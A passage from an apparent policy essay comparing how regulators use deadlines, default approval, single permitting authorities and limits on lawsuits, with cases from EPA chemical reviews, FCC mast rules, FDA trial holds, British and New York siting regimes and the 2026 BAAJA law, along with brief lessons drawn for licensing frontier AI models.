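In the end, EPA refused very few companies outright. From June 2016 to May 2022, it completed about 1,200 reviews of ordinary new chemicals. It cleared 44 percent without restrictions and 55 percent with them, held back 13 chemicals until the company supplied more information, and prohibited none. Companies can withdraw a notice when they expect a bad result, so these figures probably understate how often EPA deterred a product. Still, they suggest that most of the waiting was over conditions of use, such as limits on production, rather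 than whether to allow the chemical at all.

### Why the queue grew

The 2016 reform required a formal decision on every notice, up from about a fifth, while funding for EPA's new-chemicals programme stayed roughly level for six years. EPA estimated that the programme had half the resources it needed. In June 2022 the division had two specialists assessing risks to human health. A shortage of reviewers now makes chemicals wait longer for a decision, whereas under the old law it let more of them go to market unreviewed.

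Staffing explains only part of the delay. EPA examined 94 reviews in which companies had sent information late and found that staff sometimes had to redo the risk assessment several times, adding months. GAO looked at the programme again in January 2025 and put more of the blame on management. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, reports that GAO faulted the lack of a standardised review process, as manufacturers had. GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* reports that EPA had drafted an improvement plan the previous summer without asking manufacturers about the problems or working out what resources the plan would need.

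An agency can meet a 90-day deadline even when it must make an explicit decision. Reviews of genetically engineered microbes have the same deadline under the same law, and from 2017 to 2021 EPA finished 73 to 97 percent of them on time each year. But it completed only 13 to 40 of these reviews a year, compared with 85 to 322 for ordinary chemicals, and it cleared all but one of the microbes without restrictions.

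The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, counts 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 have passed the 90-day mark and 307 have waited for more than a year. A count of pending cases exaggerates the typical wait, because quick cases leave the queue and slow ones stay in it, but GAO's figures for completed reviews also show long delays. Delays also keep some older, more dangerous chemicals in use, because companies design some new chemicals to replace them. The head of EPA's chemicals office acknowledged this to Congress in 2022.

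### The attempt to change the law again

EPA's authority to charge fees under the chemicals law was due to expire in September 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to reopen the law. Industry witnesses had pressed for changes at hearings in 2025. Early in 2026, committees in both chambers released discussion drafts, which are bills not yet formally introduced. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, notes that the House draft covered many parts of the law, while the Senate draft concentrated on new chemicals.

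The draft from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) would have made missed deadlines more embarrassing for EPA without treating its silence as approval. The head of EPA would have had to explain each missed deadline in writing and could not have delegated the task. Companies could have suspended a review for no more than 180 days. With the basic 90 days and the 90-day extension, EPA could have taken almost a year before it was officially late. The agency could have kept a late fee only if the company had delayed the process intentionally, not just unduly. The draft would also have helped companies by raising the level of risk that EPA must show before restricting a chemical.

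The Senate draft would have sorted chemicals into faster and slower tracks by novelty and complexity. It left the time limits blank, with the placeholder "[XX]-day period", according to E&E News' *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill*. At the March hearing, Senator Alex Padilla objected that several provisions would let an unreviewed chemical through only because an understaffed agency had run out of time. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse worried that companies could stall when EPA asks for information and then receive automatic approval. Freedhoff said that letting chemicals into commerce before EPA finished its review would be a return to the 1976 law.

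The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, whose director of chemistry testified for an industry coalition, reads the draft differently. Its *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* finds only one route to market if EPA does not finish its review, the proposed "stewardship pathway". A chemical on that pathway would not join the national inventory of chemicals that any company may make. The company could use it only as described in its application, and an enforceable plan would bind everyone in the supply chain. So even on the critics' reading, default approval on this pathway would permit much less than it did under the 1976 law.

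Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended the fee authority only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). In November, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes. EPA has also been losing the people it needs to meet any deadline. Freedhoff testified that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year, along with a third of the lawyers who worked on chemical safety.

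### Phone masts

Local governments in the United States decide where phone companies can put masts and antennas. Since 1996, federal law has required them to act on each application "within a reasonable period of time", and it lets an applicant sue within 30 days if the local government fails to do so. The law did not define a reasonable period. In 2008 the wireless industry's trade association asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to set one. The association counted more than 3,300 pending applications, about 760 of which had waited more than a year.

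The FCC has since issued three main sets of deadlines, and only the rule from 2014 turns silence into an approval.

| FCC rule | What it covers | Time limit | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Antennas added to existing structures; new masts | 90 days; 150 days | Courts presume that the delay is unreasonable, but the local government can try to justify it |
| 2014 | Changes to an existing mast or base station that do not substantially alter its size | 60 days | The application counts as granted once the applicant notifies the local government |
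| 2018 | Small antennas for dense networks, on existing structures; on new ones | 60 days; 90 days | Courts presume that the delay unlawfully blocks service, and the applicant can seek a quick order |

The industry had asked for automatic approval in 2009, and the FCC declined. A company whose application was overdue for a decision still had to go to court, where the local government could defend itself by citing an unusually difficult site or the company's own delays. The 2009 rule did make these suits easier to win. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to set the deadlines in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), holding that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even on the extent of the agency's own power.

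In 2012, Congress changed the law for minor modifications so that local governments "may not deny, and shall approve" a request that does not substantially change the dimensions of an existing mast or base station. The FCC's 2014 rule sets numerical limits for what counts as substantial. Away from public streets, for example, a mast can generally be made taller by 10 percent, or by the height of one more set of antennas placed up to 20 feet from the nearest existing one, whichever is greater. Local officials have little left to decide except whether the request stays within these limits and complies with ordinary building and safety codes.

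Several local governments argued that automatic approval unconstitutionally forced them to carry out a federal programme. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), reasoning that the rule did not require them to do anything, since the application would be granted even if they did not act. A local government that thinks the request did not qualify can still go to court, so the 2014 rule shifts the burden of suing from the applicant to the authority.

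In 2018 the FCC shortened the deadlines for the small antennas used in newer networks, but again did not make approval automatic. It expected judges to order permits quickly in most cases when a deadline was missed. Cities sued because they thought the rule went too far, and wireless companies sued because it did not treat silence as approval. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), another appeals court upheld the deadlines and rejected the companies' argument. A new installation can raise questions about location and appearance that a small change to an existing mast does not, and Congress had not told local governments to approve every new installation.

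The American Broadband Deployment Act, which was before the House in 2026, combines about 20 earlier bills and would put shot clocks and limits on local fees into statute. This would make the deadlines more secure, because in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the deference doctrine behind the *Arlington* decision, although it left earlier rulings in place. A 2023 bill of the same name would have extended automatic approval well beyond minor modifications. According to the Free State Foundation's *Finding a Consensus on Accomplishing Permitting Reform* (2026), House leaders indefinitely postponed a vote on the current bill in April when it became clear that the bill would fail, largely because associations of counties and mayors opposed it. The foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation of telecommunications, supports the bill's aims, but it also describes an earlier consultation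 with industry and local officials, which found that many permitting offices lacked the resources for even their normal workload.

### Trials of new drugs

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. But human trials are approved by default. The company can begin testing the drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold".

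This works differently from the old chemicals law because the FDA can refuse easily. It can impose a hold if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risk. The agency doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous or ask a court for an injunction. Once it has ordered a hold, silence no longer counts as approval. The FDA aims to answer the company's response within 30 days, but the trial cannot start until the agency says so.

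The permission is also narrow. A first trial typically involves 20 to 80 people, who must give informed consent, and follows a written plan that sets the doses. An independent ethics board must explicitly approve the trial, so the FDA's silence alone is never enough for it to start. The company has seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that may be due to the drug, and 15 days to report other serious unexpected reactions. The FDA can halt the trial at any point. A larger trial needs a new plan, and selling the drug needs full approval.

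Volunteers in drug trials can still be badly hurt. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers took an experimental antibody called TGN1412 within a short time of one another. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The British regulator had explicitly authorised the trial, so a rule requiring explicit approval would not have protected them. Giving the drug to one person first and waiting would probably have spared the other five, and European regulators later recommended staggered dosing for high-risk first trials.

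### When default approval has worked

The authority needs an easy way to refuse. EPA and the FDA both had short deadlines and too little information about many of the products before them. The FDA could stop a trial because it lacked information, while EPA had to produce a justification for acting, and under the 1976 law the company could take EPA to court. A short deadline is much less dangerous if an incomplete application fails, or if the review period does not start until the application is complete. But an authority that can refuse too easily will do so whenever it is busy, so it should have to specify what is missing and answer promptly once the applicant supplies it.

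How much a missed deadline permits also matters. A drug company gets one small trial, and a phone company gets a slightly taller mast. But under the old law, a chemical company that started production got its chemical onto the national inventory, and other companies could then generally make it too, often in larger amounts or for different uses.

The authority must be able to quickly reverse an approval given by silence. EPA could in theory restrict a chemical after it reached the market, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of its ban on asbestos, and the agency did not ban another existing chemical under the same power before Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The FDA can stop a clinical trial with a phone call, and it receives reports that it can use to decide when to do so. Approval by silence is harder to justify for anything that cannot be recalled, such as an AI model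 whose weights others have already downloaded.

Default approval is also easier to defend when lawmakers have already settled the main question. Congress had decided that minor changes to masts should go ahead, so an office that missed the 60-day deadline was failing to carry out that decision. When an office misses the deadline for a novel chemical, no one has yet decided whether the chemical should be allowed.

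Finally, somebody has to look at every application before the deadline, even if only briefly. The FDA can find the trials that need a hold within 30 days because it has reviewers available to read the files. At the Senate hearing, Padilla said that a firm deadline might deserve serious consideration if EPA were fully staffed. At an agency that has just lost a quarter of its workforce, the same deadline would mostly increase the number of chemicals approved without anyone checking them.

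## Does putting one authority in charge remove the vetoes?

A deadline binds only the authority it applies to. If a project needs eight permits, seven agencies can decide on time and the project will still wait for the eighth. Reformers therefore also try to reduce the number of bodies that must agree. Politicians often promise a "one-stop shop", but they use the phrase for three different arrangements.

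A coordinator keeps a shared timetable and presses late agencies to act, but each agency still does its own review and can still refuse. A lead agency runs one review for all the agencies, usually producing a single document. This avoids duplicated work, but the other agencies still make their own decisions from that document. A single authority makes one decision that replaces the others, so bodies that used to decide can now only advise. Only a single authority removes veto points, while the other two arrangements can at most speed up the decisions.

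### A shared timetable

The main American coordinator is the Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council, or Permitting Council. Congress created it in 2015 under Title 41 of the FAST Act, a transport law, so the programme is called FAST-41. Developers of large infrastructure projects can apply to join. The lead agency then publishes a timetable with a date for every federal review and permit the project needs on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard. Agencies need the approval of the council's executive director to change a date significantly. FAST-41 also cuts the time limit for suing over a project from six years to two, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41*.

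FAST-41 leaves every agency's powers as they were. The Permitting Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) states that the programme changes no environmental law or review requirement and does not predetermine any decision. AI is an eligible sector, but the programme covers infrastructure, such as data centres, not the release of models.

By January 2025, more than 40 projects had completed all their federal reviews, according to the Permitting Council's *FAST-41 Guidance* (2025). The evidence on speed is mixed. In the council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the seven projects that finished an environmental impact statement in fiscal year 2024 took 2.8 years on average, 23 percent less than the council's comparison figure of 3.6 years. The renewable-energy trade group ACORE reports a smaller difference in its *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*.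 As of June 2024, FAST-41 projects took about four years, compared with 4.5 years for all federal projects from 2010 to 2018, and almost a third of the FAST-41 projects had taken longer than 4.5 years.

Neither comparison isolates the programme's effect, because developers choose whether to join. Those who want a public timetable may be better prepared than most, but the programme also attracts large, complicated projects that would be slow anywhere.

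The dashboard shows how often agencies meet their dates. The Permitting Council (2025) reported that agencies had 34 milestones to complete from April to June 2025. They completed seven and postponed 23, and the other four belonged to a project that had paused. FAST-41 allows postponements, so an agency can comply with it and still finish late.

A coordinator also needs applicants who want its help. Colorado created one for large energy, water and mining projects in 1983 and another in 2003, but the legislature let both lapse because few developers used them, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Washington State's review team for Puget Sound has done better, but it handles only habitat restoration, which few environmental agencies would want to block. Coordination seems to work best where the agencies already agree about the project and only need to organise themselves.

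### Britain's single decision

Britain went much further with the Planning Act 2008. The owner of Heathrow Airport had applied in 1993 to build a fifth terminal, and made more than 30 separate applications before getting approval in 2001. The Act created a single permission, the development consent order, for nationally significant projects such as power stations, main roads and reservoirs. One order can grant planning permission, let the developer buy land compulsorily and replace several other consents.

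At first an independent commission made most of the decisions. Since 2012 a government minister has made them, on the advice of the Planning Inspectorate, the agency that examines applications. Ministers also publish national policy statements on what infrastructure the country needs, which takes that question out of individual cases. An opponent of a nuclear plant can contest its location and effects, but the inspectors may disregard an argument that Britain needs no nuclear power.

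The procedure has six steps up to the decision. The average times below come from the Planning Inspectorate (2026), which gives no average for acceptance or the minister's decision.

| Step | Legal time limit | Average for projects finishing the step in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer prepares the project and consults on it | None | 2.0 years |
| The Inspectorate checks the application and accepts or rejects it | 28 days | — |
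| Objectors register and inspectors plan the examination | None; about 3 months expected | 4.7 months |
| Inspectors examine the application, mostly in writing | 6 months | 5.8 months |
| Inspectors write a recommendation | 3 months | 2.9 months |
| The minister decides | 3 months, but the minister can extend it | — |

The inspectors meet their two firm deadlines with only days to spare, like drug reviewers at the FDA. The planning step before the examination has no firm deadline and takes about 50% longer than it should. A minister who needs more time can announce a new date to Parliament. If the minister is late, nothing happens automatically and the application remains undecided.

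The whole process should take about 16 months from acceptance to decision. New Start's *UK infrastructure projects face five-month planning delays* describes an analysis by Conrad Energy, a developer with an interest in faster decisions. Of the 163 projects analysed, only 18.4 percent got a decision within 16 months, and the average delay was almost five months.

The UK government's *Operational reforms to the Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects consenting process* credits the Act with cutting the average time to get consent from eight years to around four. But the average then rose from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 years in 2021, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects Regime* (2025). The procedure had opened only in 2010, so any project decided by 2012 had to be fairly quick, and some of the later rise comes from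 slower projects reaching a decision.

Most of the rest probably happened before developers applied. In *How DCO timescales have changed* (2025), the consultant Alex Smith reviewed every decision up to mid-2024 and found that the process had lengthened by only about three months since the Act. That is much less than the 19-month rise in the average between 2012 and 2021, although the two measures cover different periods.

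### Why the delay moved to before the application

The 2008 Act required developers to consult landowners, local councils, specified public bodies and residents before applying. The Inspectorate could reject an application if the consultation was inadequate. Once it accepted an application, the six-month examination left little time for redesign. Developers therefore had good reason to settle as many disputes as possible, and prepare every document anyone might ask for, before any deadline applied to the government.

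Preparation took three years for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant and seven for Sizewell C, a near-copy. The National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the government, blamed uncertainty about how much consultation the law required. A proposed reservoir in the Fens, in eastern England, had spent more than 1,000 days in preparation by April 2025. Project documents now too often run to tens of thousands of pages, according to the UK government's *Planning Reform Working Paper*.

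A council or wildlife agency could no longer refuse a project. But it still had to be consulted, and it kept part of its old veto because raising new concerns could make the developer afraid to apply.

The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law that December, abolished this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025* lists this among the most significant changes to the original bill. The new application rules took effect in late July 2026, according to the Planning Inspectorate's *The planning marathon* (2026). Developers now follow government guidance on consultation instead of a statutory procedure.

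*Nationally Significant Infrastructure Project procedures* (Scanlon, Baker and Bowers, 2025) notes that ministers presented the change as a way to cut a consultation period that averages two years. The change will not save all of that time, because developers also use it for surveys, engineering and raising money. The Inspectorate's latest figures stop in June 2026, so they cannot show any effect yet.

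The reform also puts objectors at a disadvantage. The Planning Inspectorate's guide to the older procedure, *The process*, advised people that the best time to influence a project was during the consultation before an application. If developers now consult less, more disputes will reach the inspectors unresolved, and the inspectors will have six months to deal with them. Liscow recommends that the United States allow fewer lawsuits in exchange for more participation at the start, whereas Britain has been reducing both.

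### New York's siting office

New York combined a single authority with default approval. In 2020 the state created an office, now called the Office of Renewable Energy Siting and Electric Transmission (ORES), to decide on large solar and wind farms. A 2024 law extended its authority to major power lines. The section of state law titled *Application, notice, and review relating to major renewable energy facility siting* sets out the procedure.

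A developer must first prove that it has consulted the local government about local rules. ORES then has 60 days to check whether the application is complete, and if it does not respond, the application counts as complete. Within another 60 days, it must publish either draft conditions for a permit or a notice that it intends to refuse. The public has at least 60 days to comment. ORES must make its final decision within a year after the application is complete, or within six months for places such as landfills and old industrial sites.

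If ORES misses that deadline, the developer automatically gets the permit and the draft conditions become binding, unless the developer has agreed to an extension or still lacks rights to some of the land. This is much safer than default approval under the old chemicals law, because officials examine the project and write the conditions before the deadline.

ORES can also set aside any local law that it finds "unreasonably burdensome" in view of the state's climate targets and the project's environmental benefits. JD Supra reported that it first did this in June 2021, for a 185-megawatt wind farm in the town of Barre. Towns can argue that a project breaks their zoning rules, but they cannot refuse it.

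By early April 2026 ORES had issued 32 permits for projects totalling 4.8 gigawatts, according to Renewable Energy Magazine (2026). Its speed depends on whether the time is measured from the first application or from the completed one. State auditors looked at 15 projects, and the 14 that had received permits took an average of 1,333 days, or nearly 3.7 years, from first application to permit, according to the National Law Review's *Delays in Renewable Energy Siting in New York* (2024). About three years passed before the applications were complete, and ORES then decided in eight months on average, well within its deadline. Under the previous system, reviews could take up to five years.

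That average probably makes ORES look slower than it was. The audit covered only about 1,200 days, from April 2020 to July 2023, so some of the projects had almost certainly started under the previous system. Applicants still had to wait for their applications to be ruled complete, and the law did not require ORES to record that wait (Yonkers Times, *DiNapoli*). In October 2025 a state senator introduced a bill that would require ORES to keep a public dashboard.

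In a more recent case, the wait for the application to be accepted as complete was shorter, but a long lawsuit followed the permit. The developer of a 36-turbine wind farm around Prattsburgh applied in September 2022. ORES accepted the application as complete in December 2023 and issued the permit nine months later. A local group sued, and the New York Appellate Division upheld the permit in May 2026. *Matter of Prattsburgh Preservation Alliance Inc* (2026) held that the group had raised only general objections about noise and distance from homes, not problems specific to the site. The lawsuit stage lasted 20 months, more than twice as long as ORES took to decide on the complete application.

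Towns have mostly lost in court too. Several towns and citizens' groups challenged ORES's regulations in 2021. In 2023 an appeals court agreed that ORES had misclassified the regulations for environmental review but upheld them anyway, according to the Town of Otisco's *Town of Copake v. New York State Office of Renewable Energy Siting* (2024). The town of Cambria lost a separate case in 2024.

Copake, the lead plaintiff in the 2021 case, has had more success in slowing a particular project, a solar farm called Shepherd's Run that Hecate Energy has pursued there since 2017. ORES issued its first ever refusal to this project in February 2024 because Hecate had lost control of part of the site, not because of the town's objections to solar power. The rules did not let Hecate amend an application that was already complete, as Hodgson Russ' *Applicant’s Partial Loss of Site Control Results in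 First ORES Denial* explains, so the company had to start again.

Hecate filed a smaller version that December. ORES twice found it incomplete, the second time in eleven areas, and accepted it only in September 2025. In its *Solar Update* (2025), the Town of Copake called the process "rigged" and complained that ORES had overridden sixteen of its zoning rules. The following year, administrative judges told Hecate to get a flood-plain construction permit from the town, so Copake still has one permit to issue even though the law was meant to overrule the town. The judges also gave the town a limited formal role in the case. A local official believed no host community had received such a role before, according to The Millerton News' *Solar farm project ordered to obtain Copake flood plain construction permit*.

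A project can also still need permits from bodies other than the "single" authority. New York's environment department still issues permits under federal programmes (*N.Y. Pub. Serv. Law § 144*). In Britain, a nuclear plant with a development consent order still needs a site licence from the nuclear regulator.

### What a single authority concentrates

Having several veto points makes it harder to approve both good and bad projects. Suppose three agencies check a project independently, each has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw, and any of them can refuse. All three will miss the flaw less than 1 percent of the time, while a single authority with the same error rates will miss it 20 percent of the time. But if each agency also wrongly refuses 10 percent of sound projects, the three will block 27 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for the single authority.

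A badly placed solar farm does limited damage, so a state that needs hundreds of them can accept more wrongful approvals in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals. That trade is harder to justify for an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because a wrongful approval could do far more harm. When other agencies lose their vetoes, a single authority can recover much of the lost protection if it asks them to check the project and takes their warnings seriously.

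One authority is also easier for an industry to capture. An opponent of New York's projects, writing on the blog House of Green, argues that ORES approves nearly everything because developers' fees pay its staff. Britain's approval rate is similarly high, at 95 percent. These rates are weak evidence of capture, because developers tend to abandon or redesign poor projects before a final decision, and New York's applications spent years in preparation. The rates also don't show that the authorities are independent. A better test is how often an authority imposes conditions that developers oppose, or refuses a project for reasons other than missing land.

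Political pressure is easier to see. Smith attributes more than a fifth of the delays in Britain to ministers. When the Labour Party took power in 2024, it almost immediately approved three large solar farms, including one the previous government had put off deciding on. Inspectors had already finished their work on that project, so a change of minister was enough to end the delay. An American AI authority inside the Commerce Department would similarly answer to the president, and the White House already has some informal control over model releases.

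Some political control is legitimate, because voters can hold an elected minister responsible for a decision in a way they cannot hold eight agencies. It is harder to defend when a minister can postpone an unpopular decision indefinitely without giving reasons. Britain's abandoned commission would have avoided this problem, but its members did not answer to voters.

An authority for frontier models would also need advice from specialists in cyberattacks, biological weapons and the security of model weights. The wording of the legal duty to consult these advisers would determine whether they have a veto. They would have one if the authority could not begin its review until they were satisfied, and something close to one if a court could cancel the authorization over any gap in the consultation. New York requires a developer to prove only that it consulted the local government, not that the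 local government agreed. A law for AI could give each adviser a deadline, then let the authority proceed without late advice or overrule advice it rejects, provided it publishes its reasons.

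## How far can lawsuits be limited before decisions stop being accountable?

Opponents who lose before a single authority can still go to court, and a lawsuit can take longer than the authority's own decision, as it did for the Prattsburgh wind farm in New York. Outsiders also rely on judicial review to make the authority follow the law. If officials skip a required study or exceed their powers, and the government likes the result, a judge may be the only person willing and able to correct them. A limit on lawsuits that protects lawful decisions from delay therefore also makes it harder to correct unlawful ones.

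President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The act ended the six-year limit for filing suits under NEPA, the US federal environmental review law, and rewrote most of the other rules for those suits (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026). By itself, BAAJA uses five of the seven main ways to limit litigation.

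| Limit | A real example | Effect on an objector |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time to sue | BAAJA: 150 days for a NEPA suit | Must decide sooner |
| Narrower standing (the right to bring a suit) | BAAJA: only people who raised the issue in public comments and allege direct harm | Cannot sue over a problem that only someone else raised |
| One exclusive court | BAAJA: suits go to the federal appeals court for the project's region | Gets one less round of litigation and less choice of court |
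| Judicial deference | *Seven County* (US Supreme Court, 2025), a standard that BAAJA also adopts | Must show that the agency was unreasonable |
| Sending a decision back without cancelling it | BAAJA: the project may proceed while the agency corrects its review | Can win without stopping the project |
| Fewer attempts | Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 (Britain) | Cannot appeal if a judge finds the case hopeless |
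| Approval by statute, with courts excluded | Mountain Valley Pipeline provision (United States, 2023) | Cannot challenge the approvals at all |

The shorter deadline probably harms objectors the least. Bookbinder (2026) calls the bill a threat to democracy in the memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, but accepts that 150 days is more than enough for anyone who took part in the review. Objectors need to file only a one-page petition with an appeals court by the deadline, and their detailed arguments come months later. They usually sue as soon as they can, so the new limit may prevent few suits. Its main effect is to let investors know when the risk of a new suit has passed. In Britain, objectors have just six weeks to challenge a development consent order.

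Sending suits straight to an appeals court removes a stage, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* caution that it won't necessarily produce faster results.

The standing rule is harsher. Normally an objector can sue over any issue that anyone raised in the public comments, because the agency has had a chance to respond. Under BAAJA, objectors can sue only over issues they raised themselves. If a fishing group warns about a river and a residents' association writes only about noise, the association cannot sue over the river, even if the agency's answer to the fishing group was plainly wrong. Bookbinder knows of only two other federal statutes with a similar rule, and considers it a trap in both. It favours organisations that can afford lawyers to write their comments, and it encourages everyone to raise every issue they can think of,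 which gives the agency more to answer. The rule applies only to projects whose comment period falls after the signing.

### Seven County and judicial deference

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved it after preparing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. A federal appeals court cancelled the approval, partly because it found that the board had not adequately studied the oil drilling that the line would encourage at one end or the refining at the other.

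In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of five. His opinion sums up how judges should review these cases in the word "deference," as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). An agency must choose which effects to study and in how much detail, and judges should accept its choices if they are reasonable. BAAJA writes this standard into the statute, according to Bookbinder. The majority also held that the board did not have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, such as new oil wells.

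The other three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the board had no power to refuse the railway because of harm from drilling or refining, so studying that harm could not have changed its decision. Her reasoning would leave judges freer to demand a thorough study of anything an agency could act on.

The ruling also means that a court does not always have to cancel an approval while the agency fixes a flawed review, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. In *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, Marotta predicts that more projects will go ahead as a result, even where a court finds an error.

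Deference is easiest to defend on technical questions. A judge has little basis for deciding whether an AI authority should have spent three weeks or six testing a model's ability to find software flaws. But a judge can check whether the authority ran the tests the law required, considered the results and explained its conclusion, and *Seven County* leaves those checks in place.

### From the SPEED Act to BAAJA

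Congress was already working on its own limits on lawsuits. Representatives Bruce Westerman, a Republican, and Jared Golden, a Democrat, introduced the SPEED Act in July 2025. The House passed it by 221 votes to 196 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). The bill set a 150-day limit for filing suits, tightened standing, restricted what a court could order and barred challenges to categorical exclusions, which cover most routine federal actions. The America First Policy Institute's *Bill Analysis Speed Act Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development*, which supports the bill, presents these limits as a cure for "weaponized litigation".

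ENR's *House Passes NEPA Review Overhaul* (2025) reports that the bill would also have restricted agencies' power to change or revoke approvals already given, but that a late amendment let the executive branch keep delaying or cancelling offshore wind projects. A president who opposed wind power could therefore still block a project after the courts had lost much of their power to do so.

The SPEED Act went to a Senate committee and did not become law on its own. *Senators Revive Permit Reform 'Dirty Deal' with Trump White House* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BAAJA incorporated parts of the SPEED Act and of about a dozen other bills. The Senate passed BAAJA by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a prominent advocate of climate action, supported the law because it also makes power lines easier to build.

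### Winning a case without stopping the project

The most disputed part of BAAJA concerns what a judge can do after finding a violation. Courts used to weigh the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption that cancelling the approval would cause. Now a court that finds a NEPA violation can only send the review back for correction, and the approval stays in force in the meantime. A court also cannot halt construction at the start of a case solely because of a possible NEPA violation.

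Scholars of environmental and energy law criticized this provision under the heading "No Remedy for a Proven Violation" in a letter to senators, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), and objected that the bill had no hearing or committee report. Sankar (2026), writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that the bill will make NEPA almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. An agency can write a careless review, lose in court two years later and correct the document after the builder has cleared the land.

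In practice the change may be smaller than that suggests. Bookbinder acknowledges that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review, because the agency would usually fix the document and approve the project again. In the Dakota Access oil pipeline litigation, the courts found that the Army Corps of Engineers had broken the law by not preparing a full impact statement, but they let oil keep flowing while the Corps prepared one.

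Courts rarely cancel approvals, but the fear that they might can still influence officials. By removing that fear, BAAJA may do more to shorten impact statements than the 2023 page limits did. But the fear also makes officials study a project properly, so a milder reform would let courts cancel an approval for serious errors but not for minor ones.

Supporters of the new rule can also point out that NEPA never prohibited harm. If a project would illegally destroy a wetland, objectors can still sue under the Clean Water Act, and a court can stop the work. This defence depends on such laws staying strong, and BAAJA weakens several of them. According to Bookbinder, it also locks in the terms of federal permits, which would probably stop an agency from tightening a permit even after a corrected review revealed a new danger.

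An AI law could easily make the authority's review the only legal safeguard before a company publishes a model's weights. A ruling that the review was inadequate would then have little value once people had downloaded the weights, so a court would need the power to order a short pause before release.

### Fewer attempts in Britain, and none in West Virginia

Britain chose a much gentler limit. The government asked Charles Banner, a planning barrister, to review legal challenges to major infrastructure, and published his report in October 2024. An objector needs a judge's permission to bring a full case. Under the existing rules, the objector could ask for it in writing, again at a hearing and then at the Court of Appeal. Banner recommended cutting these three attempts to two, or possibly one for some cases, but did not recommend narrowing the right to sue.

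The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 abolished the written stage, so a request to bring a challenge now goes straight to a hearing. An objector who loses there can still ask the Court of Appeal, unless the judge finds the case "totally without merit". The government had put the average length of a challenge at about a year and a half, and the reform will shorten that by only some months. It reduces accountability only slightly, because a judge still hears every objector once and can still cancel an unlawful approval.

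Congress went to the other extreme for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries natural gas about 300 miles from West Virginia to Virginia. Federal energy regulators approved it in 2017. A federal appeals court in Richmond then repeatedly cancelled or suspended other approvals it needed, including permission to cross a national forest, and the cost roughly doubled. In June 2023, Congress put a section on the pipeline into the Fiscal Responsibility Act, the law that suspended the federal debt limit.

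That section ratified the pipeline's existing federal approvals and gave the Army Corps of Engineers 21 days to issue the permits the pipeline still needed. It then removed every court's jurisdiction to review those approvals, including in cases already under way. Objectors could challenge only the section's validity, and only in the appeals court in Washington. The Richmond court halted construction again in July, but the Supreme Court lifted the order within weeks, and the Richmond court dismissed the cases in August. The pipeline opened in June 2024.

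This approach makes elected politicians openly responsible for the decision, an advantage over letting an agency approve a project by not responding. But the objectors had been winning some of their cases, and Congress attached the section to a bill it had to pass within days to avoid a possible default on the federal debt. The Senate did vote separately on the pipeline, rejecting Senator Tim Kaine's amendment to remove the section by 69 votes to 30, but any change would have sent the bill back to the House with little time left. Roger Gregory, one of the Richmond judges, agreed that the court had to dismiss the objectors' cases but warned that the section was a blueprint for building pipelines by legislative decree. A separate bill, with public hearings and no looming default, would be easier to defend, even if it had the same legal effect.

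### How much delay do lawsuits cause?

Supporters and opponents of these limits use statistics that seem to contradict each other. Most of the contradiction comes from what the researchers counted.

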